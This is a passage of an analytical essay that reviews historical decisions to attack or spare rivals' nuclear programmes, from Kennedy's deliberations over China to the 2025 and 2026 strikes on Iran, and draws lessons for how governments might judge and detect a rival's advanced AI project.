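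American leaders held back because they feared a war with the Soviet Union, doubted that bombing would win it and thought it wrong to start one. These reasons were enough to restrain them without any doubt about the danger of Soviet nuclear weapons. They expected the Soviet Union to grow stronger, and they rearmed. Little of this looks like waiting for information that might show the weapons to be harmless. A leader who leaves a rival's AI project alone might likewise be convinced that it is dangerous.

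It is less clear whether the United States was waiting to attack in the years before the Soviet test. Bas and Coe suggest that it was putting off an attack until the Soviet programme came closer to success. To confirm this, historians would need evidence that American leaders meant to attack at some later stage, and the moral and military objections of 1950 make it doubtful that they did.

Fifteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test, American officials still disagreed about the effects of the Soviet bomb. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China* records a discussion among government planners over lunch in September 1964. Henry Rowen of the Defense Department pointed to the enormous growth of Soviet power since 1949 and its effect on American defence spending. He thought the first test might even have influenced Stalin's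 decision to launch the Korean War. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets had advanced less after getting the bomb than before. He also thought they had been more cautious in the Berlin crisis of 1959 to 1961 than in the crisis of 1948 and 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. But one good outcome is not enough to tell how large the risk was, and a planner in 1950 could not have known that deterrence would last.

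### Kennedy and China's bomb

The planners were discussing the Soviet test because China was about to test its own bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations dealt with the Chinese programme. President Kennedy had been alarmed by the programme from the beginning. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the work.

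Kennedy was certain about the stakes before anyone in the government had made a comprehensive study of what a nuclear China would do.

President Kennedy did not order an attack on China's nuclear programme, partly because of the expected consequences. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs warned that unilateral action could well lead to retaliation and escalation. They thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between a wider war and quick Chinese acquiescence. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

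In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether the aircraft would be shot down. He wanted better intelligence first, so that the United States would not repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that had rested more on hope than on a realistic assessment. An operating reactor would have been off limits to attack, so that autumn the United States also arranged a spy flight to find out whether a suspected reactor was running, but the flight failed.

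Of the decisions described here, Kennedy's comes closest to deliberate waiting. He wanted particular information, and his officials were preparing plans they could have used once they had it. He already believed that a Chinese bomb would be dangerous, and mainly wanted to know whether an attack would work. A leader can evidently be sure of the danger and still wait because he is unsure whether an attack would remove it. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, so nobody can know whether better intelligence would have led him to attack.

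### What the Americans learned

The government put great effort into learning more. Its main reconnaissance satellites had completed only two successful missions by December 1960, but flew 24 between January 1961 and June 1963. Burr and Richelson's account allows a comparison of what American intelligence expected at different times:

| Date of estimate | Expected first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | most probably 1963 |
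| April 1962 | probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | early 1964 at best, otherwise later in 1964 or 1965 |
| August 1964 | after the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | within six to eight months, possibly at any time |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The photographs gave analysts a much better view of the sites, but the estimates did not steadily improve. The analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had. They also mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium producer and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule. Lanzhou had produced bomb-grade uranium by January 1964. In August the analysts could see that the test site was nearly ready, but they still predicted a later test because they believed China did not have enough plutonium.

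The analysts gained evidence by waiting, but a mistaken assumption kept them from drawing the right conclusion from it. Similarly, analysts who were sure that only one kind of AI project could produce AGI might ignore a successful project of another kind.

Intelligence officers also had reasons not to reduce the leader's uncertainty. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes an argument over a paragraph in the July 1963 estimate. The paragraph said that China might take a radical new course, although the analysts thought this unlikely. Richard Ewing of the State Department wanted to remove it, thinking it was there so that the intelligence agencies could later claim to have given a warning. A leader who follows the worst-case rule would give such a paragraph great weight, even if the agencies had included it mainly to protect themselves.

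### Johnson's decision to let China test

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did the most to weaken the case for an attack by analysing how China would behave with the bomb. He concluded in 1963 that the bomb would not change the real relations of power for the indefinite future. He thought China would have to be careful because it was exposed to an American strike and could not strike the United States. He expected it to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks and gain political influence.

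In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the case for attacking China's nuclear programme. He judged that an attack could remove India's immediate reason to build its own bomb, and might keep Japan from building one. But the United States might not have found all the important sites. A successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt it underground with stronger defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify high military risks or great political damage.

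Bundy and Rowen disagreed with Johnson. Bundy thought a summary of Johnson's views played down the political consequences too much. At the planners' lunch in September 1964, Rowen accepted that China's nuclear force would remain small for a long time, but thought the consequences over fifteen years would be "horrendous". He estimated that an attack would delay the programme by two to five years, which he thought could be quite important. In early October his office projected that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

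These officials all knew what a nuclear explosion does, but they disagreed about how quickly China's arsenal would grow, how China would use it and how far ahead the government should look. Officials would probably have similar disagreements after AGI arrived, even once tests had established what the system itself could do.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and the head of the CIA, John McCone. Burr and Richelson report that the four men preferred to let the test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack only if hostilities broke out, and they would approach the Soviet Union once more about acting together. President Johnson approved these recommendations the same day. The Soviet ambassador again showed no interest.

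McCone's record of that meeting, also in the State Department volume, is strong evidence against reading the decision as a case of option value. McCone wanted a spy plane to photograph the test site. Rusk replied that the exact date of China's test did not matter to him for policy, since the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take if he had the date. McCone named several uses for the information, including talks with the Soviets, consultations with allies and leaks to the press, but he did not name an attack. The photographs therefore had no value for deciding whether to attack, although the president approved a revised plan for the flight that day.

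The administration kept open the possibility of an American strike on China's nuclear sites if China openly attacked a neighbour, which would have made the strike easier to defend before world opinion. Officials were waiting for such an attack, and they could go on waiting after China had the bomb. They had no plan to find out first whether the bomb was dangerous and to attack in time if it was.

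The 1964 decision was closer to acceptance than to waiting. The record contains little sign that President Johnson waited because he was torn between the high and low estimates. Burr and Richelson put most weight on his aversion to a confrontation with China, which also made him limit the war in Vietnam. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, and an attack a few weeks before the vote would have been awkward to explain. Burr and Richelson cannot establish how much of Robert Johnson's work the president read, so they cannot say exactly how far it changed his view of the threat.

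Delay still helped, because Robert Johnson had not yet written his studies when Kennedy first called for action. The studies relied more on reasoning about China's interests and American power than on new photographs, so someone could have written much of them in 1961. A government worried about an AI project could commission a similar study before ordering an attack. Its analysts' task would be harder than Johnson's, because the physical effects of a nuclear weapon were already known.

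China's nuclear test did not lead it to attack its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson think an attack on its nuclear sites would have done far more harm than good. The fear of proliferation looks more reasonable in hindsight, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But Johnson had questioned whether attacking China would stop other countries from building bombs, because some had their own reasons to build them.

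The debate about attacking China's nuclear programme continued after its first test. In November 1964 McNamara still thought China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy attacks on North Vietnam. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking them in 1969, though Burr and Richelson are unsure whether Moscow meant its threats. China needed years to turn a successful test into a force that could reach distant enemies, which made it safer for the Americans to let the test happen. A government could safely show the same patience with a rival's AGI project only if a similar lag followed AGI's arrival, as Mueller and Fearon expect.

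### North Korea, 1994

Thirty years later, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants. The agency called for special inspections, and North Korea announced it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann quotes William Perry, the American secretary of defense during the crisis, who later wrote that officials considered the programme dangerous and "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

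If Perry was right, doubt about the stakes did not hold the government back. But he was writing in 2002, during a new dispute with North Korea, and may have wanted to stress how firm his government had been. A government can also be prepared to risk a war without having decided to attack.

An American attack on North Korea was expected to bring heavy retaliation. Much of it would have fallen on South Korea, a US ally, because its capital, Seoul, is within range of North Korean artillery. South Korea had considered a raid itself as early as 1991, and Fuhrmann thinks the United States would probably have needed its cooperation.

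The two governments ended the crisis with a bargain, the Agreed Framework. The United States and its allies promised to supply reactors to generate electricity, and North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty and freeze its existing plants. The bargain resembles the late deals in Bas and Coe's model. It was also reversible, since the United States could still attack if North Korea broke it.

The 1994 agreement broke down after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States did not attack then, or after North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The delay still brought some benefit, because the Korean peninsula avoided a war in 1994 and twelve years passed before the first test. But the option to attack later is valuable only if the government would use it, and Seoul was as exposed to North Korean retaliation in 2002 as it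 had been in 1994.

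## Targets that leaders attacked despite doubt

In 1994, American officials were convinced that North Korea's nuclear programme was dangerous, but they chose a bargain over an attack. Other leaders have attacked on weaker evidence. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States both attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. None of the targeted countries had a nuclear weapon, and before each attack there was real doubt about whether the target was building one.

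### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for scientific research. The Israeli government was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin considered a nuclear-armed Iraq a threat to Israel's existence. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing a running reactor could cause a nuclear accident. After start-up, Iraq would still have needed years to turn the reactor's fuel into a weapon, so the chance to attack safely would end long before anyone could learn whether Iraq would try to build a bomb. Begin also faced an election three weeks after the strike, and he feared that the opposition would not attack if it won.

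Israel could expect little harm from retaliation, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and had no border with Israel. But it could expect condemnation abroad, and the United Nations Security Council did condemn the raid.

Historians still dispute what Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor achieved. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to show that it had mixed effects. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and the raid led it to start one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and harder technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

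Some critics also doubt that the reactor was a serious danger. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, and Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

An attack can destroy its target and still leave the attacker in more danger. Suppose that Iraq had a 20% chance of getting a bomb within ten years if Israel left the reactor alone. If the raid created a 60% chance of a secret programme, and that programme had a 40% chance of producing a bomb in the same period, Iraq's chance of getting a bomb would be 24% even after a flawless raid. These numbers are invented to illustrate a possibility that the two-period model leaves out, because it assumes that a successful attack ends the threat.

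### Iraq, 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's secret programme was much larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. The agencies did not want to underestimate Iraq again, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders even less willing to take a chance.

In November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney discussed reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Suskind and others have used this "one percent" reasoning to explain the invasion of Iraq.

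A leader who follows Cheney's rule treats a small chance of danger as a certainty. Suppose an attack costs 100 and has a 60% chance of working. If the danger has a 1% chance of being real, the attack is worth its cost only when the loss it might prevent exceeds about 16,700. A leader who treats the danger as certain would attack when that loss exceeds about 167. Cheney's rule also goes further than Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, under which a leader would use 1% if all credible advisers put the chance of danger at 1%.

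In public, American officials described Iraq as more than a 1% threat. Cheney said in August 2002 there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. That October the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. So the government attacked when the evidence was uncertain, but it is unclear how much doubt its leaders felt.

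Even if the agencies' estimate was right, there was little reason to think the chance to act would disappear within months. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the remaining work would take months, not years. The pressure to act came largely from the preparations for war. Well over 150,000 American troops were waiting in the region, and a long delay would have been expensive and pushed the invasion into the summer heat. Preparing an attack to keep the option open may make it harder for a leader to wait.

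American commanders expected that Iraq might use chemical or biological weapons against the invading troops. This partly undercut the case for war, since the more certain they were that Iraq had these weapons, the more harm they should have expected from attacking. The two-period model treats the chance of danger, $p$, and the cost of attack, $C$, as unrelated, but they can rise together. A rival whose AI project is about to succeed may also be best able to retaliate.

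The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had not found the feared weapons stockpiles and that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Saddam had left some doubt about whether he was armed partly to deter Iran, a motive that posed no threat to the United States. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

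### Al-Kibar, 2007

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Americans dozens of photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. In the photographs, its interior closely resembled that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced the plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test six months earlier. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. Bush refused, and Israel bombed it on 6 September.

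Both governments had much the same evidence and made opposite choices, so this is the best available test of how much doubt matters.

Bush had already gone to war over weapons that did not exist, and he told his intelligence chiefs that they had to be sure this time. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how they tested the evidence about a suspicious building in Syria. They gave photographs of it to an outside expert without telling him where it was, and within days he identified it as a North Korean reactor. A group of CIA analysts was assigned to prove that it was something else. They considered a chemical weapons plant, a missile site and a vanity project of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they found was that Syria had built a fake reactor.

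The intelligence agencies gave Bush four conclusions. Officials later told reporters how strongly the evidence supported each one, in a session transcribed as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
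| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The analysts believed that Syria wanted plutonium for weapons, because they saw no other sensible use for the reactor. They had only "low confidence" in this conclusion because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from the used fuel, and no work on a warhead. One official told the reporters that the confidence levels described the amount of evidence behind a conclusion, not how sure the analysts were of it.

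The distinction between probability and confidence resembles the one between risk and ambiguity. An analyst may think that something is 80% likely but that a single new report could change the estimate a lot. A leader who hears only "low confidence" may wrongly think that the probability is low. This may explain why accounts of what Bush heard seem to contradict each other. In Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, tells Bush that the reactor is part of a weapons programme. In Zenko's account, Hayden reports low confidence in the same conclusion, and Bush refuses to attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

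The missing evidence would probably have come too late. Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* explains that Syria was expected to load the reactor with fuel within months, after which bombing could have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. By August 2007, American officials could see no outside work left for Syria to do before starting the reactor. Syria would have had no use for a plutonium separation plant until the reactor had been running. The Americans could have attacked such a plant later, but only if they found it.

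The two governments seem to have disagreed about the stakes more than about the facts. Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, while the United States considered it a serious problem in a distant region. Suppose an attack would do the attacker 100 units of harm and has a 90% chance of destroying the reactor. If a Syrian bomb would do Israel 1,000 units of harm, Israel should attack once the chance of a weapons programme exceeds 11%. If it would do the United States 120 units of harm, the United States should attack only when that chance exceeds 93%. Two leaders who both put the chance at 80% would make opposite choices. Israel was also more exposed to Syrian missiles, but doubling the harm it would suffer from attacking would raise its threshold only to 22%.

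A demand for certainty can therefore be a sign that the stakes are moderate compared with the downsides of attacking. Zenko reports that Bush's main concern was that attacking another Muslim country would damage American interests in the Middle East. According to Ynet, Bush wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) offers another explanation, that Bush had lost the cooperation of his own intelligence agencies. After the government distorted intelligence to justify invading Iraq, the agencies did not want to support another major operation based mainly on intelligence. A false alarm can therefore raise the standard of proof for the next warning, however serious the next danger is.

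The two decisions were not independent, which seriously weakens the comparison. Hayden was sure that Israel would attack if the United States did not. Elliott Abrams, an adviser to Bush, recalls in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* that Olmert told Bush Israel would do so. Bush could therefore refuse to bomb the reactor and still expect Israel to destroy it. He had planned to expose the reactor at the United Nations and press Syria to dismantle it, and nobody knows whether he would have used force if that had failed and Israel had done nothing.

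The CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also disagreed about retaliation. Hayden's analysts thought that Assad, whom international pressure had recently forced out of Lebanon, could not stand another humiliation and would go to war. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, argued that Assad preferred to avoid direct conflict and that a war would expose a reactor he had hidden even from his Russian allies. Hayden later acknowledged that Dagan was right. Israel and the United States helped avoid a war by keeping quiet about the strike, so that Assad would feel less pressure to respond. The American government waited more than seven months to publish the evidence.

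Syria demolished what remained of the building and buried the site. The White House (2008) said that this cover-up reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, although intelligence officials told reporters the same month that they still had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Syria had a programme to build a bomb.

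Abrams and Cohen (2011), who had both served under Bush, wrote that Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor eliminated the threat for good and that neither Syria nor North Korea retaliated. The Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor* points out that the reactor did not appear to be an imminent threat, and an imminent threat is the usual legal condition for striking first. Both can be right, since a preventive attack may work and still be unlawful.

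*When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* links both raids to the "Begin Doctrine", under which Israel will do whatever it can to keep its implacable enemies from getting nuclear weapons. Such a doctrine settles part of the decision in advance. Olmert had to decide whether the Syrian building fell under an existing policy whose default was to act.

### Iran's zone of immunity and the strikes of 2025

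In November 2011 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". Iran was spreading its nuclear work over more sites and moving some of it underground, and he thought that in less than a year nobody could do anything practical to stop it. His deadline depended on how well Iran could protect its programme, so it could pass before Iran had decided to build a bomb.

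In terms of the two-period model, Barak was saying that $h$ would soon be close to 1. This was too pessimistic, at least for the United States, whose 30,000-pound bombs could reach deeper than Israel's. The American government preferred to negotiate, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and Israel had also been sabotaging Iranian plants with cyberattacks, so the case for waiting had discouraged open war much more than covert action.

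President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the level that power stations need. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. By waiting, the attackers had gone thirteen years without a large war or an Iranian bomb, but Iran had used the time to produce most of the material for an arsenal.

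American intelligence agencies still did not think that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised restarting the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran could produce a weapon within months. When Donald Trump was asked about Gabbard's testimony that June, he said that he did not care what she had said and that Iran was very close to a bomb.

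Part of this disagreement was about which event mattered. The agencies were looking for an order to build a weapon, while Netanyahu was worried about how quickly Iran could carry out such an order. If the last step takes only a few months and happens in secret, a government that waits for evidence of the order may be too late to stop it. The same problem arises in Bas and Coe's model when the programme's last stage is quick.

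Attacking had also become less risky for Israel. In 2024 it had badly weakened both Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had supported partly to deter an Israeli strike. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American forces struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and Iran fired at an American base in Qatar without killing anyone. The fighting stopped after twelve days.

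Trump said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) describes a think tank's satellite study, which found that the main enrichment plants were still severely damaged almost a year later, with no sign that Iran was rebuilding them. But bombs can wreck a plant without destroying the uranium it has already produced, so the length of the delay depends heavily on what happened to the stockpile.

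Outsiders knew less about that stockpile after the strikes than before. Inspectors could measure it until June 2025, but Iran then barred them from the bombed sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*, a November 2026 report on Iran's conditions for new inspections, quotes the head of the IAEA as saying that his agency had lost track of the material for about 18 months.

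An attack that ends inspections can create the uncertainty that leads to the next attack. While inspectors were measuring the stockpile, even an alarmed adviser had to keep her estimates consistent with their measurements. Without inspections, she can suggest that there is a hidden plant, and a leader who follows the worst-case rule would have to take her seriously.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". A few days earlier, his envoy Steve Witkoff had claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. Independent experts rejected the claim, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*. Iran had said in November 2025 that it was no longer enriching uranium.

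The war with Iran was not purely a preventive attack on a nuclear programme. Trump also called for the Iranian people to overthrow their government, which had killed thousands of protesters, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. As in 2003, the United States had assembled a very large force in the region before it attacked, so it is hard to tell how much Iran's nuclear progress affected the timing.

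Iran's response did far more damage than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Persian Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. The mild retaliation of 2025 would have been a very poor basis for predicting this response, which was probably harsher because the second attack threatened the government's survival. Estimates of deaths across the region range from about 9,000 to 15,000. In November the American defence department put its own military spending on the war at \$48.3 billion.

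Trump seems to have expected high costs. He says in JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) that he had thought oil might rise to \$300 a barrel and that he would make the same decision again. His party lost control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. A leader who cared mainly about the next election would have had good reason to wait.

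Mint's *US-Iran News LIVE Updates* reported that in June Trump dropped a plan to seize Iran's enriched uranium because troops would have had to stay in a combat zone for weeks. He wanted to avoid a "Jimmy Carter" moment, a reference to the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. He was already at war and said that an Iranian bomb was intolerable, but he turned down the operation aimed most directly at the material for a bomb.

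The new strikes damaged at least six nuclear sites, most of which the satellite study linked to the design or production of a weapon. One was Min-Zadayi, a previously unknown complex near Tehran. According to the study, Iran may have been using it to rebuild its ability to make weapons after the strikes of 2025. If so, the Americans and Israelis were right that Iran was a growing danger, but their earlier attack may have contributed to that danger. The IAEA had reported no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

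Experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said that by August 2026 Iran's main sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. Inspectors believe that some of it is under the rubble at Isfahan. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported in November that Iran has also declared an underground enrichment plant there, and that the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. That month the United States offered up to \$20 million for information about the programme, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program despite Trump’s claims* (2026).

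Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) that Iran built underground sites because of the threat of attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* also warns that strikes can force a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

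The conflict was still unresolved at the start of December 2026. Large-scale fighting had ended in the summer, but American forces carried out limited strikes in early November. Outlook India's *US-Iran War* described a proposal from Qatar that would let inspectors into the bombed sites if the United States ended its naval blockade. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials threatened to break the blockade by force, according to CBS News.

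### How the attacked targets differ from the spared ones

The table compares these attacks with three decisions to hold back. The entries describe what leaders had reason to believe at the time.

| Decision | Evidence of a weapons programme | Deadline | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held back** | | | |
| US and China, 1964 | Strong | First test approaching | War in Asia |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Fairly strong | Plutonium within months | Bombardment of Seoul |
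| US and Syria, 2007 | Limited | Fuel loading within months | Regional war |
| **Attacked** | | | |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Limited | Reactor start-up | Slight |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Disputed | No fixed date | Chemical attack on troops |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Limited | Fuel loading within months | War, which Mossad's director doubted |
| Israel, US and Iran, 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Missiles, from a weakened Iran |
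| Israel, US and Iran, 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | Missiles and an oil crisis |

Doubt about the rival's programme didn't reliably restrain these leaders, contrary to what the argument for delay predicts. The evidence was better in 1964 and 1994, when the United States held back, than in any of the cases that ended in an attack. Leaders who attacked may have felt more certain than the evidence allowed, as Begin and Trump apparently did. But even felt certainty is a poor predictor of attack, since Kennedy also felt certain about China and did not attack.

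Deadlines explain the timing of some attacks better than they explain the decision to attack. Israel struck the reactors in Iraq and Syria shortly before it expected them to start. But the United States did not attack China in 1964, even though China's first nuclear test was approaching. In 2003, the leaders who invaded Iraq had no clear sign that they were about to lose the chance to attack.

The target's ability to retaliate best fits the pattern of which targets leaders attacked. North Korea could devastate Seoul, and a war with China might have drawn in the Soviet Union, whereas Iraq in 1981 was busy fighting Iran. Israel held back from attacking Iran around 2012 but attacked in 2025, after Hezbollah and Iran's air defences had become much weaker, although American intelligence still saw no decision by Iran to build a bomb. Iran's uranium stockpile had also grown, so its weaker ability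 to retaliate may not fully explain the change.

The different American and Israeli choices over Syria suggest that the stakes matter too. Israel took part in four of the five attacks in the table. It is widely believed to be the only state in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, so its record fits Burdette and Demelash's view of monopolists better than the American record of the 1940s does. But the Soviet Union was much harder to attack than Iraq or Syria.

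Eight decisions, several of them by the same governments, can't show how much each factor contributed. Fuhrmann and Kreps's larger sample suggests the opposite about retaliation.

### Selection effects and nuclear-armed equals

How cases enter the historical record can also distort the comparison. In a hypothetical set of 100 programmes, 50 are in countries that can hardly retaliate and 50 are in countries that can retaliate severely. Governments seriously consider attacking 20 programmes in the first group and two in the second, and they attack half of those they consider in each group. A historian who studies only the attacks that governments considered will find that they went ahead half the time in both groups. She may conclude that the threat of retaliation makes no difference, although governments attacked ten programmes in the first group and only one in the second.

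This is a selection effect, an error that arises when the cases studied are not typical of all the cases that matter. Here it would hide much of the deterrent effect of retaliation, because leaders rule out the most dangerous attacks before anyone writes a plan. It can also make attacks look more effective than they would usually be. Osirak and al-Kibar were single, exposed buildings, and Israel might not have attacked them if they had been dispersed or deep underground. Cases are also missing because some governments never began a programme for fear of an attack.

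No case in the table involves two nuclear-armed equals. One reason is that these attacks were meant to stop a state from getting its first nuclear weapon, and two states with large arsenals are both past that point. Another reason may be that leaders are too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack. Either reason could explain why there are no such cases, so their absence isn't evidence of how strong that fear is.

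Nuclear powers have had other reasons to fear each other's research. In the 1980s Soviet leaders worried that American missile defences might one day weaken their ability to retaliate, but they did not bomb the laboratories. India and Pakistan had each considered attacking the other's nuclear sites, but in 1988 they agreed not to. These examples favour the prediction of restraint, although missile defence was far from working, and India and Pakistan signed their agreement before either had tested a bomb as a declared nuclear power.

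This evidence therefore does not cover an attack by the United States or China on the other's AI project. If the spared targets differed from the attacked ones mainly in their ability to retaliate, each country has strong protection against an open strike. But a decisive AI project could also threaten that protection by making its owner's rivals doubt that they could still retaliate. No leader in these cases faced such a threat from a country that could already destroy her own.

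## What can be learned about a rival's AI project, and how soon

In 2007 American and Israeli officials could compare photographs of a building in Syria with a known reactor. Nobody has a comparable picture of a decisive AI project, so a leader has to judge a rival's project from indirect signs. In the two-period model, waiting for those signs is worthwhile only if a decisive project is likely to set off a warning (the chance $q$) and unlikely to get beyond the reach of an attack first (the chance $h$).

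Much of the current evidence on both comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that have measured their own research. It gives some idea of what even a very well-placed observer can learn about an AI project.

### Signs visible from outside

Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply during construction. Governments can also estimate a rival's stock of chips from manufacturers' sales and export licences. Some of this information is public, since the research institute Epoch AI publishes data on AI data centres and chip sales.

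Signs of construction reveal the size of a rival's AI project early, because a data centre takes many months to build. They don't reveal whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

A government that tracked only a rival's chips and electricity could also miss the most worrying kind of change, which is AI speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was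 not the cause, and guessed that much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a company's accounts may be a better indicator of its progress than its buildings are.

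Outsiders can test any model a company has released, but released models may not show how fast the company is progressing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that argument fails when the company's internal models are included.

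Staff movements are harder to interpret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the work had become secret. A government might similarly notice that a rival's best AI researchers have stopped publishing or have moved to a military laboratory. It would then know that a project probably exists, but not how far it has got. AI researchers may also stop publishing because their companies want to keep discoveries from competitors, an explanation that did not apply to the physicists.

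### Progress inside the laboratory

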